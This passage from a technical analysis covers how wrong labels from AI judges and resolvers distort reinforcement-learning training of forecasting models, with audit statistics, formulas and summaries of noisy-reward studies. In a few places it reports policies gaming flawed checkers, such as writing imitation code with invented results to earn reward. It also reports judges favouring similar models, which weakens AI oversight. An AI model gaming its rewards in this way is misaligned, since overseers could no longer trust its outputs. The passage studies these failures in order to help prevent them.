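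A disputed ruling is still the correct label for training a trading model, because it determines who gets paid. For a model meant to forecast events, the ruling is only evidence of what happened, so developers may do better to leave disputed markets out. This would remove few questions overall, but probably a larger share of the ambiguous ones.

### How large an audit has to be

A single error rate does not show which way the errors go. For that, a developer needs the false-positive rate, which is how often the judge says yes when the truth is no, and the false-negative rate, which is how often it says no when the truth is yes. About 29% of FutureSearch's questions resolved to yes, so a random sample of 100 contains roughly 30 whose true answer is yes and 70 whose true answer is no. The expert found one error of each kind. Applying FutureSearch's own method to each group separately gives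 these intervals:

| Type of error | Found in the audit | 95% interval | Wrong labels in 10,000 questions, 30% of them yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | 1 of about 30 | 0.8% to 17% | About 20 to 500 |
| False positive | 1 of about 70 | 0.3% to 7.6% | About 20 to 530 |

The audit's results are consistent with a resolver that misses one event in six or one that misses fewer than one in a hundred. They therefore cannot show whether the resolver is biased toward answering "no", which is the main concern when a search finds nothing.

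An auditor would need about 1,100 questions whose true answer is yes to measure a false-negative rate of around 3% to within one percentage point. If yes outcomes were as common as they were for FutureSearch, the auditor would have to settle about 3,700 questions to find that many, which would take about 800 hours at 13 minutes each.

Auditors can save time by starting with the questions on which the models disagree. FutureSearch's three Gemini agents differed on 131 questions, which an expert could check in about 28 hours. Auditors still need to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because the agents can all make the same mistake. If the expert checked 300 of these, which would take another 65 hours, and found no errors, the error rate among unanimous verdicts would probably be below 1%.

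A larger sample does not correct for the expert's mistakes. If the resolver is wrong on 1% of questions and the expert on a different 2%, they will differ on 3%, and the resolver will appear to be wrong three times as often as it is. Two experts could catch many of these mistakes by judging the questions separately and then discussing those on which they differ, but this would double the cost.

### Comparing the labels in training

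To test directly how much a model judge's errors affect the trained model, researchers can train two copies of the same policy on the same questions, one with human labels and one with the judge's, and compare them on new questions that people have settled carefully. Even a precise error rate would not show this effect.

The results from Turtel and colleagues provide only indirect evidence of how model verdicts compare with human ones. In *Future-as-Label*, a policy trained on a model's labels became better at forecasting Metaculus questions, which shows that such labels can work but not how much better human ones would have been. Their 2025 work added model-written questions to Polymarket's, but this changed the number and type of questions as well as the source of the labels, so the effect of the source can't be isolated.

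A developer could compare model and human verdicts directly without thousands of hours of new human work. It could take 10,000 questions that Kalshi has already settled, use Kalshi's outcomes as the human labels, and have a resolver settle the same questions again. At half a cent per verdict, the resolver's labels would cost about $50, although a resolver that searches more thoroughly would cost more.

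Detecting a difference would be the harder part. If the resolver disagreed with Kalshi on 5% of the questions, the two training sets would differ in only 500 of their 10,000 labels, and random variation between training runs could easily hide the effect. The developer would need several runs with each set and a much larger test than the 293 Metaculus questions in *Future-as-Label*. Reporting the results by subject would also help, since Kota's resolver matched Kalshi far more often on sports than on companies.

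## What a model learns from wrong labels

A proper scoring rule gives a policy the highest expected reward for stating the true chance of a yes label. This is also the chance of the event if every label is right. But when a judge sets the labels and sometimes errs, the two chances differ, and the policy learns to predict the judge's verdict instead of the event.

### The forecast that earns the most reward

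Let p be the probability of an event, given everything the policy knows when it forecasts. Let a be the judge's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate. A yes label can arise in two ways:

- The event happens and the judge records it, which has probability p(1 − b).
- The event does not happen but the judge records it anyway, which has probability (1 − p)a.

The chance of a yes label, q, is the sum:

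q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The expected Brier score of a forecast f is then (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The policy controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals q. Any other proper scoring rule also gives its best expected score when f equals q.

Suppose a resolver gives a yes label to 1% of events that did not happen (a = 0.01) and a no label to 10% of events that did (b = 0.10). Out of 1,000 events that each have an 80% chance, 800 happen, and the resolver labels 720 of them yes. It also gives a yes label to 2 of the 200 that did not happen. That makes 722 yes labels, so the policy gets the highest reward by answering 72.2%.

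When events are rare, even an accurate resolver can badly distort the forecast. Suppose each of 1,000 events has a 2% chance of happening and both of the resolver's error rates are 3%. The resolver will give a yes label to about 19 of the 20 events that happen and about 29 of the 980 that don't, so most of its yes labels are wrong. The forecast that scores best against these labels is about 4.9%, more than double the true chance, even though the resolver is right 97% of the time.

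Rearranging the formula gives q = a + (1 − a − b)p, a straight line from a for impossible events to 1 − b for certain ones. With both rates at 3%, the policy learns to keep its forecasts between 3% and 97%. With the resolver that misses one event in ten, it learns to understate chances above about 9% and overstate those below.

This distortion can be easy to miss in an average score. When forecasts are scored against what really happened, stating q instead of p raises the expected Brier score by (q − p)². The increase is 0.006 for the 80% event and only 0.0008 for the 2% event, even though an insurer who relied on the forecast for the 2% event would charge more than twice the right premium. If the same judge also labels the test questions, q gets a better expected score than p.

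Developers may know little about how large the problem is. FutureSearch's audit, for example, is consistent with a false-positive rate anywhere from 0.3% to 7.6%. If the resolver also misses one event in 30, a policy trained on its labels would learn to forecast between 2.2% and 9.4% for an event whose true probability is 2%, depending on the false-positive rate.

### Reversing the distortion

A developer who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true probability:

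p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b)

This correction turns 0.722 back into 0.8 and 0.0488 back into 0.02. The developer can apply it to the finished forecasts or, with the Brier score, to the labels before training. With both error rates at 3%, a label of 1 becomes 1.032 and a label of 0 becomes −0.032. The average label then equals p again, so a forecast of p gets the best average score.

The correction needs accurate error rates, especially for rare events. If the false-positive rate is 3% but the developer believes it is 1%, the correction only reduces a probability of 4.9% to 4.0%. A developer who believes the rate is 5% gets a negative probability. The false-positive and false-negative rates must also add up to less than 1, because at 1 the verdicts carry no information about the event.

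A harder condition to meet is that the error rates must be the same for every question. Suppose a resolver never misses famous events but misses 40% of obscure ones, and a quarter of the events that happen are obscure. Its overall false-negative rate is 10%. For events with an 80% chance, the policy learns to answer 80% when the event is famous and 48% when it is obscure. Correcting with the overall rate raises these forecasts to 89% and 53%, so the forecast for famous events, which was right, becomes too high, and the forecast for obscure events is still far too low.

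The formula also describes only the prediction that gets the best expected score, which training may not reach. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the policy will exaggerate q instead of learning it.

### One wrong label in a group of rollouts

GRPO compares the rollouts on one question with each other, so it matters whether a judge's mistake affects all of them or only some. A resolver's mistake affects all of them. In *FutureWorld*, for instance, every rollout on a question gets its Brier reward from the same recorded outcome.

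Suppose four rollouts forecast whether an event will happen, and it does. The table shows how far each reward is above or below the group's average, first with the correct label and then with a wrong one.

| Forecast | Label "yes" (correct) | Label "no" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.7 | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | +0.16 |
| 0.3 | −0.28 | +0.32 |

The wrong label reverses the ranking of the forecasts, so training most strengthens the reasoning that led to the worst one. The rollout that answered 0.9 loses twice as much as it would have gained from the correct label.

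An answer matcher can mislabel just one rollout in a group. Suppose two of four rollouts on the Ukrainian question name the right person, one as "Yulia" and the other as "Yuliia", and the matcher accepts only "Yulia". With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, training makes the "Yulia" answer more likely and the "Yuliia" answer less likely, along with the two wrong ones, so the policy learns to prefer one spelling of the correct name.

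GRPO averages over a group, but a larger group dilutes such mistakes only if they are independent. Xin (2026) tested this in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, using 24,998 groups of eight answers to math problems, written by a small Qwen model and checked by fixed rules. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight answers with that correlation give as much information about the checker's errors as about 1.7 independent answers (8/(1 + 7 × 0.53)).

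The correlation was near zero for answers with units and well above 0.4 for fractions and square roots, which are harder to parse. Part of it may come from the difficulty of the problems, which Xin did not separate from the form of the answers. With a resolver the correlation is 1, so eight rollouts share a single verdict. Adding rollouts therefore gives no protection against a wrong label, though adding questions at least averages out errors that go in different directions.

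Correlated errors can do less harm than independent ones at the same rate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs. They ran three tests on each program, which gives a reliable reward, and deliberately reversed some of the results. The model's best validation score was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 when they reversed the results for whole groups of rollouts 10% of the time, and 0.864 when they reversed the results for individual rollouts at the same rate. GLM4-9B showed a similar gap, although some of these settings had only one or two training runs.

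This is probably because individual errors spoil more comparisons. With groups of eight, a 10% error rate puts at least one wrong reward into 57% of groups, whereas reversing whole groups at the same rate affects only 10% of them. Plesner and colleagues also show that with right-or-wrong rewards, reversing a whole group produces a policy update of the same size in the opposite direction. At a 10% rate, the reversed groups cancel an equal number of correct ones, leaving 80% of the original signal on average. The cancellation is less exact for Brier rewards, as the table above shows.

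### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner and colleagues then raised the share of reversed groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the 0.890 it reached with clean rewards. At 30% it was 2 points lower, and at 40% and above it dropped substantially. The model had started at 0.487, so at 30% it still made most of the gain it made with clean rewards.

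These results are imprecise because there were only 90 validation problems. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The researchers also redrew the errors each time the model returned to a problem, so a later pass could undo an earlier mistake, whereas a resolver's wrong label stays in the dataset.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain why a model can learn even when many rewards are wrong. If a is the share of wrong answers marked right and b is the share of right answers marked wrong, a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The right answer earns more as long as a + b is below 1, so errors below that level only shrink the difference and slow learning. If a + b is above 1, training makes the model worse. The researchers found this predicted reversal when they trained a small Qwen model on Python problems.

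According to their theory, a model with enough training reaches the same accuracy despite the noise, but real training runs end sooner. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports results from Rad and colleagues' experiments at a + b = 0.7. Accuracy was 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives.

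The survey also shows that tolerance for wrong labels depends heavily on the model. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the original model, both of which can turn slower learning into a permanent loss.

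### The dispute over contaminated noise tests

Wrong labels in real datasets are usually plausible mistakes rather than random ones. To imitate them, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers the model had produced. They reported that even when every label was wrong, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of what it reached with correct labels, which suggested that labels hardly mattered.

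Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 labels from this dataset, which was supposed to contain only wrong ones, and found that 8 were right. The checking program had rejected some of them because the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and others because it didn't recognize the right answer in a different form.

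Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem and removed every problem whose label matched one, 16.4% of the total. A model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of contest problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format, so it apparently learned no mathematics from the labels.

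They then varied the share of wrong labels. The average loss across the benchmarks rose from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%, and they concluded that no level is safe.

Researchers also disagree about why rewards unrelated to the answer can raise scores. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, while a Llama model could do so only 3.8% of the time. Others think the training procedure amplified useful habits the model already had. The gains largely disappeared on newer problems and on other models, so they are poor evidence that rewards can be assigned carelessly.

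Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict between the "good enough" and "destructive" findings to the type of error, since Plesner and colleagues reversed rewards at random while Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes. But Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also used the model's own mistakes, replacing the right label with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most of the seven combinations of model and subject they tested, models trained with up to 30% wrong labels performed about as well as models trained on clean labels. Qwen models still improved on math and science when up to 70% of labels were wrong, whereas Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong.

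Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large a loss counts as harm. A loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise is well within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results, and it could look "close to clean" on a training curve. A developer may prefer a loss of that size to checking thousands of labels by hand.

Labeling mistakes made by people can cause larger losses in accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into SQL, the language of database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for noise did not consistently help. In the math experiments, it failed even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate, probably because it treats errors as equally likely on every question.

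### Wrong labels a policy can and cannot reach

GRPO can strengthen only answers that the policy gives. A wrong label therefore misleads the policy only if some rollout's answer matches it, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* If no rollout matches the label, the policy learns nothing from the question.

They trained Qwen3-4B on 800 math problems with both kinds of wrong label. The unreachable labels were strings the model was unlikely to write, and the reachable ones were wrong answers it had just given. The table shows the model's average accuracy on six math benchmarks, which was 24.8% before training.

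| Share of wrong labels | Policy cannot reach them | Policy can reach them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Reachable wrong labels did more damage than unreachable ones at every noise level, but the difference was large only at 10% and 90%. With 90% reachable wrong labels, the model ended up worse than before training. The gap was wider on three benchmarks outside mathematics, where the model trained at 70% noise averaged 54.7% with unreachable labels and 46.7% with reachable ones.

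A yes-or-no forecast can always earn some credit under a wrong label, because any probability above zero earns some when the label is yes. In a free-text forecast, the wrong label may be an answer that no rollout gives, such as the name of a particular politician, so no rollout earns credit for matching it. The label still affects training if the reward also scores stated confidence, as in OpenForecaster's training. Every rollout is marked wrong, and those with the lowest confidence are penalized least, so the policy learns to state lower confidence in answers that may have been right.

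### Random and systematic errors

In most of these experiments, the errors did not depend on how the policy phrased its answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which follow a pattern in the question or the answer. The researchers trained a small Qwen model and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals. A program can always determine the right answer in this task, and they built specific flaws into that program.

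Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. Even in an extreme case, where the program rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved. But a policy can adapt like this only if the judge accepts right answers in some form. If a judge rejects every right answer on a subject, the policy learns nothing about that subject.

Systematic false positives were more dangerous. When the program accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, nearly every rollout earned the reward after about 50 steps. This left almost no differences in reward for GRPO to use, and accuracy leveled off below that of clean training. When the program accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model began to write imitation code with invented results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Accepting the word "Certainly" only caused a plateau,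 because the model could open with that word and still do the arithmetic correctly.

The error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the researchers rewarded near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, but the results were worse than when near misses on both sides were rewarded, especially for OLMo. This is probably because errors on one side keep pushing the model in the same direction, while errors on both sides roughly balance.

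When the researchers used the flawless program's verdicts for one training step in ten, the models that had stopped improving recovered most of the lost accuracy. Preventing the collapse required using them at every second step. A forecasting project could do the equivalent by adding questions whose outcomes humans had judged to its training set, although nobody in these studies tested that.

A resolver normally does not see the forecast, so its systematic errors depend on the question. It may, for example, miss more company news than sports results. Gupta and Joshi find that such errors, which a policy cannot trigger, tend to lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm. They would probably not make a forecasting policy collapse, but the policy would learn a different distortion for each subject. Answer matchers and outcome graders read the policy's output, so the results on false positives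 apply more directly to them.

### What carries over to forecasting

When labels contain random errors, the right answer to a math problem still earns the most reward, so a model with enough training can still find it. This does not hold for forecasts stated as probabilities. The same errors move the best answer from the event's true probability, p, to the probability that it is labeled as having happened, q, and further training only brings the model closer to q.

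Adding more questions does not help either. Among 1,000 independent events that each have a 2% chance of happening, luck typically moves the share that happen by about 0.4 percentage points. Labeling error rates of 3% raise the share of yes labels by 2.9 points, however many questions there are.

Even correct labels are noisy, and Xu et al. warn that rewarding a policy based on a single outcome can teach it to rationalize that outcome. If the label is wrong, the policy may learn to rationalize something that never happened.

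The noise also makes wrong labels harder to find. For math problems, Yang and colleagues replaced a suspicious label with the policy's most common answer if that answer had been stable and was becoming more frequent. With half the labels wrong, this raised average accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9% when the wrong labels were answers the policy could produce, and from 36.1% to 44.9% when they were not. The method works because a math problem has one right answer, and training on correctly labeled problems helps the model find the answers to the others.

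In forecasting, a surprising outcome looks just like a wrong label. Suppose a policy correctly gives each of 100 events a 90% chance, and 10 do not happen. If a developer changed those 10 labels to match the policy's forecasts, all 100 labels would be yes, and the policy would learn to answer 100%. It is safer to have people check the labels to which the policy gave a low probability, along with a random sample of the rest.

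A model trained repeatedly on the same questions may also remember them, and it can then get more reward by reproducing each label, right or wrong, than by stating q. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that after enough passes, outcome rewards can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping early. Showing each question only once, as Turtel and colleagues did in their 2025 work on Polymarket questions, largely avoids this problem.

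Turtel and colleagues reported better Metaculus scores in *Future-as-Label*, but the policy's forecasts of rare events could still be distorted, because such distortions barely change an average Brier score. A developer could test for this by having people settle questions to which the policy assigns a probability of about 5%. If 2% of those events actually happen, about 350 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Settling them would take about 76 hours at 13 minutes each. The people's false-positive rate would need to be well below 2%, or their mistakes would make the policy's forecasts look right.

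## When the judge and the trained model share mistakes

Wrong labels are hardest to notice when the policy's answers match them. The policy may learn to match them during training, because something in the question predicts when the judge will be wrong. Or it may make the same mistake as the judge before training starts, in which case the rewards reinforce the mistake from the first step.

Suppose a training set includes questions on whether small companies will win supply contracts. Newspapers rarely report such deals, so the resolver often finds nothing and records a "no" even when the company won. A policy that starts with accurate forecasts can recognize these questions by their subject, and training teaches it to lower its forecasts for them.

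But the policy originally learned from text that rarely mentions such deals, so it may underestimate small companies from the start. If it does, its forecasts match the labels and training doesn't correct them. A rollout with a higher, more accurate forecast gets a lower reward on average, so training makes its reasoning less likely.

### Tests that repeat the error

Suppose half of these companies win their contracts, and the resolver records 40% of the wins as "no" but makes no other mistakes. Then only 30% of the labels are "yes". The table shows the average Brier score for each of two forecasts.

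| Forecast | Scored on recorded labels | Scored on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.3 improves the score on recorded labels by 0.04 and worsens the score on true outcomes by the same amount. If the same resolver also labels the test set, the test shows an improvement, and adding more test questions just makes this wrong result more precise. A policy that already forecast 0.3 before training looks well calibrated throughout. Accurate labels would have moved it to 0.5, but these labels keep it at 0.3.

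The problem can be hard to see in a resolver's overall accuracy. If contract questions make up 5% of the set, the missed wins amount to only 1% of all labels. A random audit of 100 questions would include about five contract questions and, on average, one wrong label. Real question sets have topics of about this size. Bosse and colleagues classified 61 of FutureSearch's 1,499 questions as being about oversight of Iran's nuclear program, so their expert's random sample of 100 probably included about four of those.

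Once a developer suspects a particular subject, checking its labels takes little time. In the example, 29% of the "no" labels on contract questions are wrong, so a random sample of 20 would contain about six errors, and the chance of finding none is about 0.1%. Checking all 20 at 13 minutes each takes a little over four hours. The checker needs a source that the resolver did not use, such as company filings.

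A test can also favor a forecaster built on the same model as the resolver. FutureSearch compared forecasters using its resolver's labels, most of which Gemini 3 Pro had decided. Gemini 3 Pro also came first as a forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.149. Shared beliefs probably explain little of this gap, because the expert found faulty verdicts on only 4 of 100 questions. For them to explain the whole gap, Gemini would have had to score about 0.375 better than GPT-5 on each of those questions, for example by forecasting 34% where GPT-5 forecast 70% and the label was "no".

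Questions resolved by people avoid the circularity, but they may cover different events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues suggest that Metaculus questions often concern prominent events with broad coverage. A model judge is least likely to err on such events, so the Metaculus results would barely reflect a distortion on obscure subjects.

### When a blind resolver adds only noise

The resolver used by Turtel and colleagues reads later news and never sees the forecasts. They argue that its errors "introduce noise but do not induce endogenous reward signals", whereas judges that reconsider the same information the policy had can pass on their own biases.

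The argument is correct that a policy that only forecasts cannot influence the resolver. But the resolver's errors are harmless noise only if they balance out and are unrelated to anything the policy can see. In the contract example, the resolver also does not see the forecasts, but its errors depend on the subject of the question, which the policy reads.

The resolver's own prediction affects its verdict mainly when the later evidence is thin. If a league publishes the result of a match, a resolver that would have predicted the other team will still record the right winner. But with thin evidence, the resolver has little more information than the policy had, so it has to rely on its own prediction. Its verdict is then a second forecast, rounded to yes or no, and the resolver resembles the judges that Turtel and colleagues wanted to avoid.

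Suppose the evidence is clear for 80% of questions, and for the rest the resolver records whichever outcome seems more likely. Events with a 40% chance are then labeled yes 32% of the time (0.8 × 40%), and events with a 60% chance are labeled yes 68% of the time (0.8 × 60% plus the remaining 20%). The policy learns to make forecasts that are too extreme, even though the resolver was right about which outcome was more likely. If the resolver wrongly considers the 60% events unlikely, only 48% of them are labeled yes, and the policy learns to consider them unlikely too.

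There is some direct evidence that models fall back on stored knowledge. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that as researchers removed evidence, a fact-checking model's internal state moved toward the state it had with no documents. The shift was small on one dataset of scientific claims, where the measured alignment between the two states rose from 0.427 to 0.456. This measure describes the model's internal state, so we can't infer from it how many verdicts changed.

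When evidence is thin, a resolver may also treat the absence of reports as a "no", as in most of Kota's examples. Either habit produces errors that a policy can predict, because a question's subject often indicates how much coverage the event will get.

Turtel and colleagues discard questions that the resolver cannot settle confidently, which helps if its confidence falls when evidence is missing. But a resolver that treats a lack of evidence as proof that an event didn't happen may be confident and wrong. A developer could test for this by having the resolver forecast each question before it reads the later news, and then having people check a sample of its verdicts. If the wrong verdicts usually match the resolver's forecasts, it is probably relying on its prior beliefs where evidence is missing.

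### How often models make the same mistakes

A judge from another developer may still share the policy's beliefs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers would tempt almost anyone.

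Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. So although a stronger judge makes fewer errors, a strong trained model is more likely to share those that remain.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. They also had models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled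 for accuracy.

This favoritism matters most for outcome graders, which often have no reference answer. An answer matcher is given the recorded outcome, so it relies less on its own answer. Kim and colleagues also point out that a judge relying on its own answers underrates models more accurate than itself. Such a judge marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. A policy that became more accurate than the judge would lose reward for those correct answers.

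Models from different developers also make similar forecasting errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

That figure overstates how far the models share false beliefs. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters both gave each event its true probability, their errors would have a correlation of 1, though neither would be biased. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared false belief.

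A resolver that treats silence as "no" errs in the opposite direction. A policy that starts out biased toward yes might forecast 60% in the contract example, where the true rate is 50% and the labeled rate is 30%. Training would at first improve its forecasts by moving them toward 50%, then make them worse by moving them below it toward 30%.

Models with a common origin share the most mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave four small models questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for separate runs of the same model and 0.40 for different models. Part of the similarity comes from training on preferences between answers. In one family of models, Direct Preference Optimization raised the error correlation between runs from 0.56 to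 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The focus on misconceptions may exaggerate these numbers, but they are a reason not to build the policy and its judge from the same model.

These studies make it plausible that a policy and its resolver share mistakes in forecasting projects. But none of them compares the policy's forecasting errors with the resolver's labeling errors, so they don't show how common shared mistakes are.

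### Which of the judge's errors a policy inherits

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) traced how judges' errors passed into trained models over 814 training runs. The models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Most of the judges saw only the question and the answer, so they had to grade from memory too, much like a resolver with no evidence. Yue and Vance trained the models on 750 questions at a time and tested them on others.

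A judge's mistakes about single answers mostly did not carry over to other questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, because the policy had memorized wrong answers specific to the training questions.

The judge's mistakes about a whole kind of question did carry over to the trained model. In the training set, a judge built on Qwen3.5-9B rejected eleven of Llama's twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the former-state capitals that it had known before and that were not in the training set. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama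 gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

The judge, too, had the information it needed to grade the answer correctly. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right as the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because Yue and Vance had set the threshold at about 98%. They set it that high because, at the default setting, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to abstain.

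To confirm the cause, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. The list was otherwise as strict as the strict judges.

| Former-state answers rejected, out of 12 | Known capitals Llama refused | Known capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

With a more lenient list, which accepted as many answers as the answer key, changing the same twelve verdicts from accept to reject raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. Each setting had only two or three runs, but every Llama run with all twelve rejected had more refusals than any Llama run with none rejected.

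Llama also refused more often than the rewards justified. Even with four of the twelve answers rejected, answering a question about a capital earned an average reward of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know", yet Llama refused 85% of these questions. It also refused most of the questions about former-state capitals whose answers its own judge would have accepted.

Overall figures did not reveal the loss, because the judges changed which questions the policies gave up on but not how many. Out of every 100 new questions, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 that they knew how to answer, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections.

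A forecasting policy would probably react less sharply, because the policy in this experiment could only answer or decline. A forecaster can move from 50% to 30%, and a proper scoring rule gives it the most reward for stopping at the labeled rate. Nobody has tested whether forecasting policies overshoot in the same way. The result still suggests that a dozen labels that share an error can affect the answer to every later question on the same subject.

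Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge. They sampled 32 answers from the untrained policy and used the most common one as the answer key if at least 20 samples agreed. Policies trained this way earned about as much reward on new questions as those trained with the real answer key, and they kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals.

The exception was Qwen on one set of trivia questions, where it was often confidently wrong. Training on its own answers rewarded those errors, and it scored 3.4 points (out of 100) lower than a policy trained with the answer key. The judge and the policy were the same model, so they had the same false beliefs. This method would be of little use for forecasting, because a policy rewarded for agreeing with itself learns nothing from events.

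Testing the judge before training is more useful. A developer can give the judge the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently and count how many it rejects for each kind of question. For a resolver, the developer can similarly compare the share of questions it labels yes with the share people label yes in each subject.

### What more judges can and cannot fix

An obvious remedy is to add a judge from another model family. How much this helps depends on how accurate the new judge is as well as how different it is. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard covariance formula for the chance that two judges both accept a false claim. If the judges do so at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

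chance that both err = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the judges' errors were independent. The second is the covariance, which is the additional overlap because the same claims mislead both judges. The table applies the formula to a case where the first judge accepts 10% of false claims.

| Second judge | Its error rate | Correlation | Chance that both err |
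|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Other family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Other family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |

The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families, using one method of reading the models' internal states. In the table, choosing a judge from another family helps, but the benefit disappears if that judge is slightly less accurate. The measured rates were similar for both kinds of pair. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With another method of reading the internal states, the rate was lower for same-family pairs (8.4%) than for cross-family pairs (8.9%).

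Larger panels run into a limit. If J judges have equally variable errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is:

σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ)

As the number of judges J grows, the variance of their average score approaches ρσ², the part due to errors they share. With a correlation of 0.39, ten judges reduce the variance by 55% compared with one, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 61%.

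Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine judges from seven model families make the same errors. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Together, the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from nine independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. The test deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so judges may share fewer errors on plain questions of fact.

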